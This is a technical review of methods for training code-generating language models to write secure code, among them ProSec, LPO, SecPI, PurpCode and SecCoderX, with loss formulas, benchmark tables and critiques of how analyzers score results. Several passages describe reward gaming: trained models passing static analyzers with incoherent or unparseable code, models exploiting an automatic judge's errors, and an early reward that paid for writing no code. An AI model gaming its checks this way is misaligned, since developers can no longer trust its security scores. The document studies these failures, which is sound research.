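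A program's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so dividing by the length gives an average per token. Otherwise, longer programs would score lower just because they have more tokens. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference between the two averages, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the secure program's average should exceed the other's. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero once the secure program's average exceeds the other's by much more than the margin, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

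Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the model slightly prefers the joined string. The model's average log probability is −0.7 for the vulnerable program and −0.9 for the secure one, so the loss is 1.24. If training moves the averages to −1.1 and −0.6, the loss falls to 0.47.

The loss depends only on the difference between the averages, so it would also be 0.47 if they moved to −2.0 and −1.5. The model would then prefer the secure program but be less likely to write it than before training. Preference optimization can therefore make a model worse at writing either version, which is a second reason to include ordinary coding pairs.

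### What ProSec achieved

Xu and colleagues report that models trained on ProSec's data were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's, with no loss of utility.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) later re-tested ProSec and found much worse results. It compares three models before and after ProSec training, on CyberSecEval and CWEval. Because CyberSecEval has no functional tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well each program worked. For CWEval, the benchmark's own unit tests measured functionality and its attack inputs tested security. The combined score in the table gives a secure program credit for how well it works and an insecure program zero. It resembles a secure-pass rate, except that partly working programs earn partial credit.

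| Model | Cleared by CyberSecEval's analyzer | Combined score, CyberSecEval | Combined score, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| with ProSec | 77.0% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| with ProSec | 71.7% | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 32.0% | 32.9% |
| with ProSec | 69.3% | 16.1% | 25.0% |

After ProSec training, more code passed the analyzer in all three cases, but every combined score fell. CodeLlama's functional score on CyberSecEval's tasks dropped from 36% to 14%. The share of CodeLlama's CWEval programs that passed the security tests fell from 24% to 16%, although a program may fail a security test because it crashes.

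There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The re-test accompanies a rival training method, and its version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on pairs made for CodeLlama, although ProSec is meant to use the target model's own mistakes. The CodeLlama results are harder to dismiss because ProSec's team has released its own trained version of that model, listed in Hugging Face's *Released ProSec Checkpoints & ProSec paper*.

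The two accounts of utility can both be right, because the harm shows up on some measures and not others. On a stricter version of HumanEval, CodeLlama solved 26% of the problems in one attempt both before and after ProSec training, but its chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell from 57% to 35%. Its answers had probably become less varied. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models had shown a similar pattern, with stable scores on general problems but more broken programs on the security tasks.

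### How the signal spreads over unchanged code

SimPO was designed for answers that differ throughout, such as two summaries of an article, but a vulnerable program and its repair are mostly the same. For example, in a 100-token function that looks up a user, the first 60 tokens are the same in both versions, the next 10 write and run the query, and the last 30 fetch and return the row. We assume for now that the two versions have the same length.

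The first 60 tokens follow the same text in both programs, so the model gives them the same probabilities and they cancel out of the loss. The last 30 don't cancel because they follow different queries. SimPO raises the probability of `return row` after the parameterized query and lowers it after the joined string, although the line is harmless in both programs. Changing the log probability of each of those 30 tokens by a third of a unit widens the gap between the programs as much as changing each of the 10 query tokens by a whole unit. Training can therefore reduce the loss considerably while teaching the model little about placeholders.

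Repairs usually add code, which creates another problem. SimPO divides each program's log-probability by its length, so the first 60 tokens, which both programs share, have slightly less weight in the longer, secure program than in the vulnerable one. Their contributions no longer cancel, and the loss makes the model slightly less likely to write the opening of the function.

Hasan and colleagues argue more generally that spreading the loss over every token weakens the signal from the few that matter. They use masks, as SVEN and SafeCoder did, but within a preference loss.

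### DiSCo: pairs from a stronger model

Hasan and colleagues built DiSCo, the training data for LPO, by first collecting 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's CWE website and the documentation of two analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit. They also listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely. In each prompt, they gave GPT-4o an issue and a library and asked for a vulnerable program, an explanation of the flaw, a version that fixes it with as few changes as possible, an explanation of the fix, and a short instruction that fits both programs without mentioning the issue. When they asked for pairs without this material, GPT-4o tended to produce easy examples of common flaws.

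CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, either because the fix had failed or because the program had some other flaw. GPT-4o then revised the programs using the analyzers' reports, and the share fell to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision lowered it to 9.4% but made the code worse.

The final dataset has 9,987 examples covering 431 CWEs, compared with 1,268 examples and 25 CWEs for SafeCoder. It cost about $100 to make. It contains only Python, and none of its programs or fixes come from real projects.

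In one published example of these pairs, the task is to fetch data from a web address with Python's `requests` library. The vulnerable version turns off certificate checking and selects an outdated encryption protocol. The secure version turns checking back on, but it also adds a time limit and an error handler that prints a message and returns nothing. The vulnerable version would not run, because it passes `requests.get` a `context` argument that the function doesn't accept. CodeQL and Bandit analyze code without running it, so they could not detect this error.

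### Training in two stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer a request with short security reasoning, $R$, followed by the secure program. The reasoning names a CWE that might apply, describes it, and explains why the secure program avoids it and the vulnerable one doesn't.

In the second stage, LPO compares two answers that begin with the same reasoning. Let $a^+$ be the reasoning followed by the secure program $y^+$, and $a^-$ the same reasoning followed by the vulnerable program $y^-$. The mask $m^+$ has a 1 for each token that appears only in the secure program and a 0 for everything else, including the reasoning. The mask $m^-$ does the same for the vulnerable program. The localized difference is

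$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(a^+_t \mid a^+_{<t}, x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(a^-_t \mid a^-_{<t}, x)$$

and the loss is

$$L_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_t (1 - m^+_t)\log \pi_\theta(a^+_t \mid a^+_{<t}, x)$$

The first term is SimPO restricted to the changed tokens. In the user lookup, it raises the probability of the placeholder and the separate argument, lowers the probability of the string joining, and excludes `return row`. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining tokens, which keeps `return row` likely after the secure query. Its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.05.

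The masks mark differences between the secure and vulnerable programs, including some that have nothing to do with security. In the `requests` example, the masks also assign 1s to the time limit and the error handler. On average, they mark 26% of the tokens in DiSCo's secure programs and 16% in its vulnerable ones, whereas the repairs in SafeCoder's mined pairs changed about 9%. DiSCo's secure programs are also longer than its vulnerable ones, with an average of 20.4 lines compared with 17.8. LPO may therefore teach a model to add defensive code in general along with the actual repair.

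### What localization added

Hasan and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on four sets of security tasks. The table gives results for SecurityEval, which has 121 unfinished Python programs, and for the Python problems in HumanEvalX, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. A program counts as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit reports any issue in it, even one unrelated to the CWE that the task targets. The SimPO results are for models trained with SimPO on the DiSCo data.

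| Model | Measure | Original | SafeCoder | Fine-tuning on DiSCo | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Insecure | 56.0% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| | Pass rate | 47.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Insecure | 55.6% | 51.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| | Pass rate | 30.4% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Insecure | 54.6% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
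| | Pass rate | 27.4% | 32.8% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | Insecure | 56.3% | 49.8% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% |
| | Pass rate | 33.2% | 42.1% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 38.9% |

Plain fine-tuning on DiSCo accounts for more than half of the improvement. SimPO and the older preference method DPO added almost nothing to it. LPO cut the insecure share further for every model, by 8 to 20 percentage points. Across all four sets of security tasks, it gave the lowest insecure share in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was Phi-2 on the tasks from the early Copilot study, where 74% of its programs were insecure after LPO, compared with 64% after fine-tuning alone.

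Models trained with LPO have higher pass rates than the original models, but much of the gain comes from using DiSCo as ordinary training data. Compared with fine-tuning alone, LPO made little difference to the pass rates of three models and lowered Mistral's by more than eight points. SafeCoder also had a higher pass rate than LPO for three of the four models.

Hasan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using StarCoder2:

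| Version | Insecure, SecurityEval | Pass rate, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without localization (SimPO) | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the fine-tuning term in the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without security reasoning | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without the first training stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |

The full version of LPO used a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 5.4, compared with 2 and 0.5 for SimPO, so the first two rows don't isolate the effect of the masks. The third row is a closer comparison because it adds the masks without the extra term and keeps SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$. It cut insecure programs from SimPO's 32% to 8%, but also cut the pass rate from 38% to 27%. The masks therefore seem to be responsible for most of the security gain, though LPO also needed a higher learning rate. They also lowered the pass rate, which the extra term corrected.

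ProSec trained with SimPO on every token and still improved its analyzer scores, so an unlocalized loss can help. Pairs that start from a model's own mistakes may give a stronger signal than pairs from GPT-4o, but neither team tested this.

LPO also reduced flaws that its training examples did not target. When the team removed every example labelled with a CWE that appears in either of two test sets, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, 16.6% of StarCoder2's outputs on SecurityEval were insecure, only five percentage points more than with the full data. LPO generalized better than SafeCoder did. However, GPT-4o had revised the secure programs to remove any issue that the analyzers reported, so the model could still have learned about the removed CWEs from the remaining examples.

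SafeCoder eliminated SQL injection from StarCoder2's test programs, but LPO did not, which the team attributes to a lack of suitable examples in DiSCo. Hard-coded passwords also remained, probably because many of DiSCo's "secure" programs contain them.

The security and general-ability tests also used different prompts. On the security tasks, the prompt ended with a heading for a security thought, so the model reasoned about possible flaws before writing code. On HumanEvalX, the prompt had the model write code directly. The published security scores therefore describe a model that reasons about security first, while the pass rates describe one that doesn't. The scores don't show how secure the code is when the prompt doesn't mention security, although security alignment is supposed to make code secure in that case.

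### When the detector reports nothing

Both papers treat a program as secure if the analyzers report no issue. Bhatt and colleagues checked ProSec's analyzer against 50 programs per language that they had labelled by hand. They found that 96% of the programs it flagged were insecure, but that it caught only 79% of the insecure programs.

Suppose the analyzer flags 30 of 100 programs, about the average in their 2023 tests. At those rates, about 29 of the flagged programs are truly insecure, and so are about 8 of the 70 that it clears. Training the model on pairs that the analyzer selected teaches it to avoid the flaws that the analyzer can detect, but not the ones it misses. If the number of flagged programs then drops to 5 and the 8 missed ones remain, the number of insecure programs falls from about 37 to about 13, which is a large improvement. The analyzer now clears 95% of the programs,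 but it catches fewer than 40% of the insecure ones, down from 79%, so its accuracy on ordinary code no longer applies.

The true result could be better than this, because the training may also reduce flaws that the analyzer can't detect. It could also be worse, because a model can pass an analyzer without writing secure code, for instance by replacing a flagged pattern with an equally dangerous one that no rule covers. When Hasan and colleagues trained without the extra term, the model tended to produce incoherent code or code that would not parse, which can pass analyzers as secure.

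Using CodeQL and Bandit to evaluate LPO has the same problem, because GPT-4o revised the training programs in response to their reports. Without this revision, 30.7% of StarCoder2's code on SecurityEval was rated insecure, compared with 11.4% with it. Part of that difference must reflect a real improvement in security, since the unrevised data presented many flawed programs as secure. But the revision also taught the model to write code that these two tools don't flag, and the same tools were then used to evaluate it.

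One of DiSCo's programs shows how revision can satisfy an analyzer but break the code. The program reports a file's type by passing the file's name to a system command. After one round of revision, it was still open to command injection, in which an attacker hides a second command in the name. After three rounds, it ran the command safely, without the system's command interpreter. But it also put quotation marks around unusual names, and without the interpreter nothing removes them. The command would look for a file with quotation marks in its name, and fail on a name as ordinary as `my report.txt`. Hasan and colleagues present the result as over-engineered, but it also has a bug that a single functional test could have caught.

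Other researchers have found faults in the same tools. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL's rule missed a program that requests memory and immediately uses it without checking that the request succeeded. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, call CyberSecEval's analyzer restrictive and incomplete. They also found that many of the benchmark's code-completion prompts contained comments mentioning insecure practices. Removing these comments raised models' scores by 12% to 22%, so the benchmark was partly measuring how models respond to these hints.

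Santos de Moura and colleagues chose CWEval because its attack inputs avoid some of these problems. ProSec's combined scores on CWEval fell in the re-test, and the LPO experiments did not include it.

Concentrating on a few tokens has worked better there in another form. Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which a teacher model picks out the tokens that make a program secure, and each of those tokens earns a bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty evenly over the whole program. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote working and secure code for 28.9% of CWEval's C and C++ tasks before training, 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 38.5% with the token rewards. In Python, the figures were 45.0%, 45.8% and 54.2%. Fine-tuning on the same team's data without reinforcement learning had already reached 32.7% in C and C++ and 47.8% in Python, so the token rewards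 account for only part of the gain. CWEval has only a few dozen C and C++ tasks, so the ten-point improvement in those languages is about five more programs.

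## SecPI and PurpCode: training a model to reason about security without being asked

SafeCoder and ProSec train a model on the program it should write. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, so developers can also try to change what it thinks about. LPO did this to a limited extent, with a short piece of reasoning about security that had to be requested in the test prompt.

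*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler et al., 2026) fine-tuned reasoning models to look for weaknesses even when the prompt doesn't mention security. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan et al., 2025) had earlier used reinforcement learning to teach an ordinary model to reason about safety rules, and also trained it to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

### What models know and what they think of

Reasoning models can avoid many flaws when asked to. When Vero and colleagues added to BaxBench's prompts a general reminder to follow security best practices, the secure-pass rates of o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rose considerably, while those of non-reasoning models barely changed. In a few scenarios, including a logging service, the output went from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that when five older models, including GPT-4o, reviewed 89 vulnerable programs they had written themselves,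 they caught 70.

Models often don't mention security in their reasoning unless reminded. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searched the reasoning traces of six current open-weight models for words related to "secure" and "vulnerable". On CWEval's tasks, five of the six used such words in fewer than half of their traces. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of working programs failed the security tests.

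Even when a model mentioned security in its reasoning, 5% to 61% of its working programs were insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. In one task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix chosen by the user. It noted early on that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but its check covered only slashes and empty strings. An attacker could enter `evil.com#` and send the request to `evil.com`, because the `#` ends the part of the address that names the server.

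### The limits of a reminder

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that returns "Welcome, " followed by a username, for display on a web page. The open reasoning model QwQ 32B inserted the name unchanged. If someone registers as `<script>alert(1)</script>`, the browser runs the name as code, an attack called cross-site scripting. When the prompt asked for secure code, QwQ reasoned about security but only stripped spaces from the name. The fix is to replace characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text.

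A reminder can also make a model worse at tasks where security doesn't matter. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, asking for code without vulnerabilities lowered o4-mini's pass rate from 73.1% to 69.0% and o3's from 59.4% to 52.3%. The paper's text gives o3's drop as 6.2 points, but the figures in its table differ by 7.1. Each score comes from one answer per problem, so part of each drop could be chance. Across four open models, the effect of the same request ranged from a 5.8-point drop to a 1.2-point gain, so the paper's claim that reminders consistently harm functional correctness is too strong.

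Vero and colleagues also tried prompts that named every vulnerability to avoid, which a developer could rarely do in practice. These prompts gave the highest secure-pass rates, but they also generally reduced the number of working programs. In *Broken by Default*, an explicit security prompt improved results by only 4 points on average, and instructions to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on memory-allocation tasks.

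### Moving a prompt into the weights

Prompt internalization trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced an early form, called context distillation. Let $C$ be the prompt, $X$ the text that follows, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

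It reaches zero when the trained model without the prompt gives every continuation the same probability as the original model with the prompt. If $C$ asked for secure code, the trained model would then write code as though it had received that request.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used a version that needs only the model's output. They had a model solve a task with detailed instructions and a scratchpad for its working, then fine-tuned it to give the same final answer without either. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes safety prompts as prime candidates for this kind of training because they stay the same across requests.

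SecPI removes the instructions but keeps the working, because the model needs the reasoning to find the flaw. Let $x$ be the coding task and $z$ the reasoning and program that a teacher model wrote after seeing both the task and a security prompt. The student is trained with the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{SecPI}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x)$$

The security prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so the student learns to produce the security reasoning from the task alone. Unlike SafeCoder and LPO, SecPI uses no vulnerable programs or masks.

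### SecPI's three steps

1. **Filter ordinary coding tasks.** Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode-V1, a collection of 487,000 synthetic problems, and had a language model pick out tasks that someone could plausibly solve with vulnerable code. This left 1,327 tasks, all in Python. Uncontrolled recursion and path traversal, in which a filename leads outside the permitted directory, were the most common risks.
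2. **Have a teacher reason through the risks.** DeepSeek R1 solved each task under a prompt that told it to list CWEs that might apply, write working code, and then make sure that the code contained none of them.
3. **Fine-tune without the prompt.** The student model trained on each task together with the teacher's reasoning and program.

For a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole process cost less than $100, about half of which went to the teacher's answers. Training took under 32 GPU-hours.

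SecPI doesn't use a static analyzer to select its data, so the student doesn't learn to satisfy one tool, which ProSec's models might. But it also doesn't test the teacher's programs, so some may be broken or vulnerable. The team suggests filtering them in future work.

After training, QwQ solved a C version of the welcome-message task securely without a reminder. It first worked out how much memory the message needed. It then reread the task, determined that the text would appear in HTML, and replaced five special characters in the name.

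### More secure code, fewer working programs

The table compares each model without a security instruction, with the teacher's detailed prompt, and after SecPI training without that prompt. Names ending in D mark models fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's output. The paper doesn't list the CWEval pass rate separately, so it is calculated here by dividing the secure-pass rate by the secure share.

| Model | Version | CWEval secure-pass rate | CWEval secure share | CWEval pass rate (implied) | LiveCodeBench pass rate |
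|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Original | 48.2% | 57.5% | 84% | 59.4% |
| | Detailed prompt | 60.7% | 77.6% | 78% | 59.4% |
| | SecPI | 62.2% | 87.5% | 71% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | Original | 46.9% | 63.4% | 74% | 53.2% |
| | Detailed prompt | 48.1% | 75.7% | 64% | 52.3% |
| | SecPI | 54.1% | 85.2% | 63% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | Original | 29.6% | 53.7% | 55% | 52.0% |
| | Detailed prompt | 32.9% | 64.7% | 51% | 48.5% |
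| | SecPI | 37.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | Original | 40.8% | 60.9% | 67% | 53.8% |
| | Detailed prompt | 46.7% | 73.4% | 64% | 54.7% |
| | SecPI | 49.2% | 79.8% | 62% | 55.3% |

SecPI raised the secure-pass rate of all four models on CWEval, by 9.3 points on average. CWEval tests the code with attack inputs, so this is stronger evidence than a drop in analyzer warnings would be.

The team also says that training preserved functional correctness, which is harder to accept. The paper's text reports changes of −6.8 to +2 points on LiveCodeBench, though its table shows a 7.0-point drop for Qwen 14B-D. On CWEval, the implied pass rates fell by 5 to 13 points. SecPI made enough of the programs that still worked secure to outweigh this loss, but a developer would have more broken code to fix.

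The detailed prompt alone raised QwQ's secure-pass rate by 12.5 points, compared with 14 for SecPI, and didn't lower its LiveCodeBench score. For the other three models, training added 2.5 to 6 points more than the prompt did. The main practical advantage of training is that users don't have to know what to ask for, although a company that runs a model could add the same instruction to every request. The trained model still writes out its security reasoning each time, so training doesn't eliminate that computation.

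### BaxBench after practice with its format

The original models rarely built a working BaxBench back end, so Wang and colleagues first trained them on similar tasks. They converted KodCode problems into 484 specifications for web servers and paired each with all 14 BaxBench frameworks, which produced 6,776 tasks. A reasoning model attempted the tasks, and the team kept the solutions that passed generated functional tests.

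SecPI then raised QwQ's secure-pass rate to 22.0%, from 18.2% according to the paper's abstract or 18.4% according to the rest of the paper. Both starting figures are for the model already trained on the format. The other three models gained 1.6 to 2.0 points. For Llama 70B-D, the detailed prompt worked as well as training, though the team advises caution about such small differences.

In one BaxBench task, QwQ had to write a logging service in Go. Before SecPI training, its code wrote each message to the log unchanged. After training, its code rejected messages with line breaks, which prevents log injection. Most models in Veracode's tests wrote code that allowed this attack.

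### What the training taught

Training on only 437 examples raised QwQ's secure-pass rate by almost 10 points, which suggests that SecPI mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. Most of the drop in its LiveCodeBench score had also appeared by then, and training on more data improved security further with little additional drop.

The training tasks don't have to involve security. When the team trained QwQ on KodCode tasks that the filter had rejected, the secure-pass rate rose by 7.6 points. Training it on contest problems instead lowered the rate by 2.3 points. The team argues that the rejected tasks still involve realistic programming and prompt useful analysis, while security reasoning about self-contained contest problems is mostly invented.

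Part of the gain comes from using a stronger teacher. QwQ's secure-pass rate rose by 14 points when DeepSeek R1 was the teacher, but by 8.6 points when QwQ trained on its own prompted answers. Training on its own answers is internalization in the strict sense, since one model is both teacher and student, and it kept about two thirds of the detailed prompt's gain. Qwen 32B-D gained just 0.7 points from its own answers.

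A teacher prompt that named the actual CWEs for each task produced the most secure code when used directly, but training on the resulting answers worked much less well than training on answers to the ordinary detailed prompt. The teacher had treated the listed weaknesses as requirements, so the student didn't learn how to discover them.

After training, QwQ's reasoning on CWEval contained at least one general security word 100% of the time, up from 46% before. It contained keywords for the specific flaw in the task 52% of the time, up from 15%. Keyword matching is a crude measure, but these results suggest that the trained model still overlooks many of the flaws that CWEval tests.

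The model can also identify the right flaw but defend against it incorrectly. In one of the team's showcase examples, QwQ had to write code that reads a file from a given directory without letting the filename lead elsewhere. It identified path traversal, rejected names with slashes, and checked that the file's full path began with the directory's path. But `/home/user/dataset` also begins with `/home/user/data`, so a link inside the permitted directory could lead to a file in the neighbouring one. QwQ considered these two paths in its reasoning and wrongly concluded that the check would distinguish them.

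### Transfer to other languages and flaws

Although the training tasks were all in Python, SecPI improved results on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. QwQ's secure-pass rate on these tasks rose by 14.0 points, and the other models' rates rose by 4.5 to 6.1 points.

To test transfer between types of flaw, the team sorted CWEs into an injection group and a memory-safety group. They trained QwQ on tasks that involved only one of the groups and tested it on the other.

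The published table of results contains an error. For training on injection flaws, it gives a secure-pass rate of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3%, which is impossible because the secure-pass rate can't exceed the secure share. Swapping the table's two rows would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean that QwQ's original pass rates in the two groups were only about 39% and 46%, compared with 84% on CWEval as a whole. The numbers make more sense if the table's rows and columns were exchanged:

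| Trained on | Tested on | Secure-pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 64.4% → 73.3% | 64.5% → 89.3% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 25.3% → 51.3% | 29.5% → 68.8% |

This reading also fits the abstract, which reports a 9.9-point gain on memory-safety flaws after training on injection, close to the 8.9 points here. The appendix doesn't repeat the scores, so only the team could confirm the correction.

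The transfer is substantial on either reading, whereas SafeCoder did not reliably improve security on CWEs outside its training data. SecPI teaches a procedure that applies to any weakness the model already knows about, which probably explains the difference. The method again has a drawback, as the pass rate on memory-safety tasks fell from nearly 100% to about 82% under the corrected reading.

### PurpCode: learning rules, then practising them

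Liu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. They adapted OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written safety rules and then practises applying them.

In PurpCode's first stage, rule learning, the model receives a request along with instructions for judging the user's intent, a list of allowed and forbidden content, and notes on security weaknesses likely in code for that request. For a request to load a YAML configuration file, a note might recommend `yaml.safe_load`. The model writes eight answers, each with a safety analysis followed by a response. Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru checks for vulnerabilities, unit tests check that the code works, and a language model checks whether the answer helps with attacks. PurpCode then fine-tunes the model on one answer that passes, using a prompt that omits the detailed notes and keeps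 only a shorter safety message.

This is prompt internalization too, but PurpCode's notes name the relevant weaknesses, an approach that worked poorly in SecPI's experiments. PurpCode follows the fine-tuning with a much larger stage of reinforcement learning without the notes. The prompts for this stage include about 78,000 on code security, 46,000 on ordinary coding, 11,000 harmless security questions and 8,000 malicious requests. PurpCode used DeepSeek R1 to create the code-security prompts by turning known vulnerable programs into requests that would lead to similar code.

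At first, the model could earn the full security reward by writing no code at all. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives two secure programs, one refusal and one vulnerable program. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.73, 0.73, 0.24 and −1.70, so training slightly encourages the refusal. If the fourth program is also secure, the refusal's advantage falls to −1.73. Refusing is therefore a useful fallback while the model still writes vulnerable code, but training discourages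 it once the model can do the task safely.

### PurpCode's results

| Measure | Original | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Secure-pass rate, CWEval in Python | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Harmless security-related requests answered | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
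| Pass rate, HumanEval+ | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |

Rule learning alone made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests, and reinforcement learning corrected this. University teams had tried to break a smaller version of PurpCode, and the final model responded safely to 98.2% of their malicious requests, compared with 94.7% for the original model.

The code-security gains are less certain. CodeGuru scored the CyberSecEval programs and had also supplied the security reward during training. CodeQL, which scored the CodeLMSec programs, is a more independent check, but neither benchmark tests whether the code works. CWEval tests both security and whether the code works, and the gain there was much smaller. Its scores move in steps of four points, which implies 25 tasks, so the improvement amounts to two more programs passing.

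PurpCode also had a reminder to write secure code during these tests. Its system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, forbade vulnerable code and warned that static analyzers would check the answer. The comparison models received the same prompt, but the results don't show how secure PurpCode's code is without it.

Wang and colleagues tested PurpCode on nearly all of CWEval, in every language, and report a secure-pass rate of 30.9%, compared with 62.2% for QwQ after SecPI. Most of that gap comes from the base models, since QwQ scored 48.2% before any security training, 17 points above the fully trained PurpCode. The test also appears to have used a prompt without security instructions, unlike PurpCode's own training and evaluation. On BaxBench, PurpCode scored 18.4%, slightly higher than the 17.3% that Qwen 32B-D reached with SecPI.

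SecPI requires less training than PurpCode, since it uses 1,327 worked examples and no reinforcement learning. But it starts from models that already reason at length, and neither paper applies both methods to the same base model.

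## SecCoderX: reinforcement learning with a vulnerability detector as the reward

ProSec collects a model's mistakes once, before training starts, so its preference pairs go out of date as the model trains on them. After the model has learned to parameterize its queries, more pairs about queries built by joining strings help it little, and no pair covers mistakes that the training introduces, such as leaving out half of the program. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new programs as its weights change, and each update depends on how those programs score.

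PurpCode already used reinforcement learning, with a static analyzer supplying the security score. Wu, Du and colleagues replaced the analyzer with a language model they had trained to detect vulnerabilities. They introduced this method, SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, which also re-tested ProSec.

### What a model gains from practising on its own output

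Security training often makes a model write fewer working programs, and reinforcement learning may reduce this loss. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, the algorithm behind PurpCode. When both versions did equally well on the new task, the GRPO version had kept more of its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own answers. Such training can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time, so its behaviour changes less.

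Training on fresh samples seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the preference method DPO did much better with newly generated pairs than with a fixed set, and slightly better than GRPO.

But a model trained against an automatic judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of Danish language tasks, DPO on fixed pairs improved a model slightly, while DPO on fresh pairs barely helped. *CroCo* attributes this to the model learning to produce features that the judge overvalued. None of these three studies trained models to write secure code, but they suggest that SecCoderX depends heavily on its detector.

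### Turning old vulnerabilities into new tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks but no example answers, because the model writes its own. Datasets for vulnerability detection contain thousands of flawed functions from real projects, but not the requests that might have led to them. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each flawed function and describe five or ten kinds of software in which similar code could appear. For each description, a model then wrote a coding task likely to lead a programmer into the same weakness. The programming language was usually chosen at random, and the model was told not to hint at the weakness. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs in C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python.

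One of the original functions, written in C, reads a default directory from a server's settings and has a flaw called link following. One task based on it asks for a Java method that checks that a deployment tool's target path exists, is a directory and is writable. A straightforward solution would also accept a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, so an attacker who planted one could redirect the tool's files.

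Another task from the same function includes an explicit instruction to reject paths that leave the workspace through `../` or "other tricks". The model can solve that task by following the instruction, without having to identify the risk on its own.

### A detector that knows what to look for

Wu and colleagues rejected static analyzers because they cover a limited set of weaknesses, often need code that compiles, and are too slow to score thousands of programs at every training step. They instead trained a detector based on Qwen3-8B, first on about 37,000 code samples with explanations by GPT-4.1 that describe what the code does, list plausible weaknesses and check for each one. They then used reinforcement learning on further samples, with a reward of one point for each correct verdict.

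Every SecCoderX task is labeled with the CWE it was designed to provoke, and the detector receives this label along with the program. For the user lookup, it would check for SQL injection. The label raised the detector's average F1 score on four test sets from 64.0% to 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags.

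These scores overstate how well the detector separates vulnerable programs from safe ones. About half of the test programs appear to be vulnerable, in which case a detector that flagged every program would score 66.7%. SecCoderX's detector flags 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but its precision implies that it also flags almost 60% of the safe ones. On PrimeVul, a collection of flaws from real C and C++ projects, it flags vulnerable and safe programs about equally often. The tests are hard because many of the safe programs are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, so the detector may do better on the varied programs that a model writes during training.

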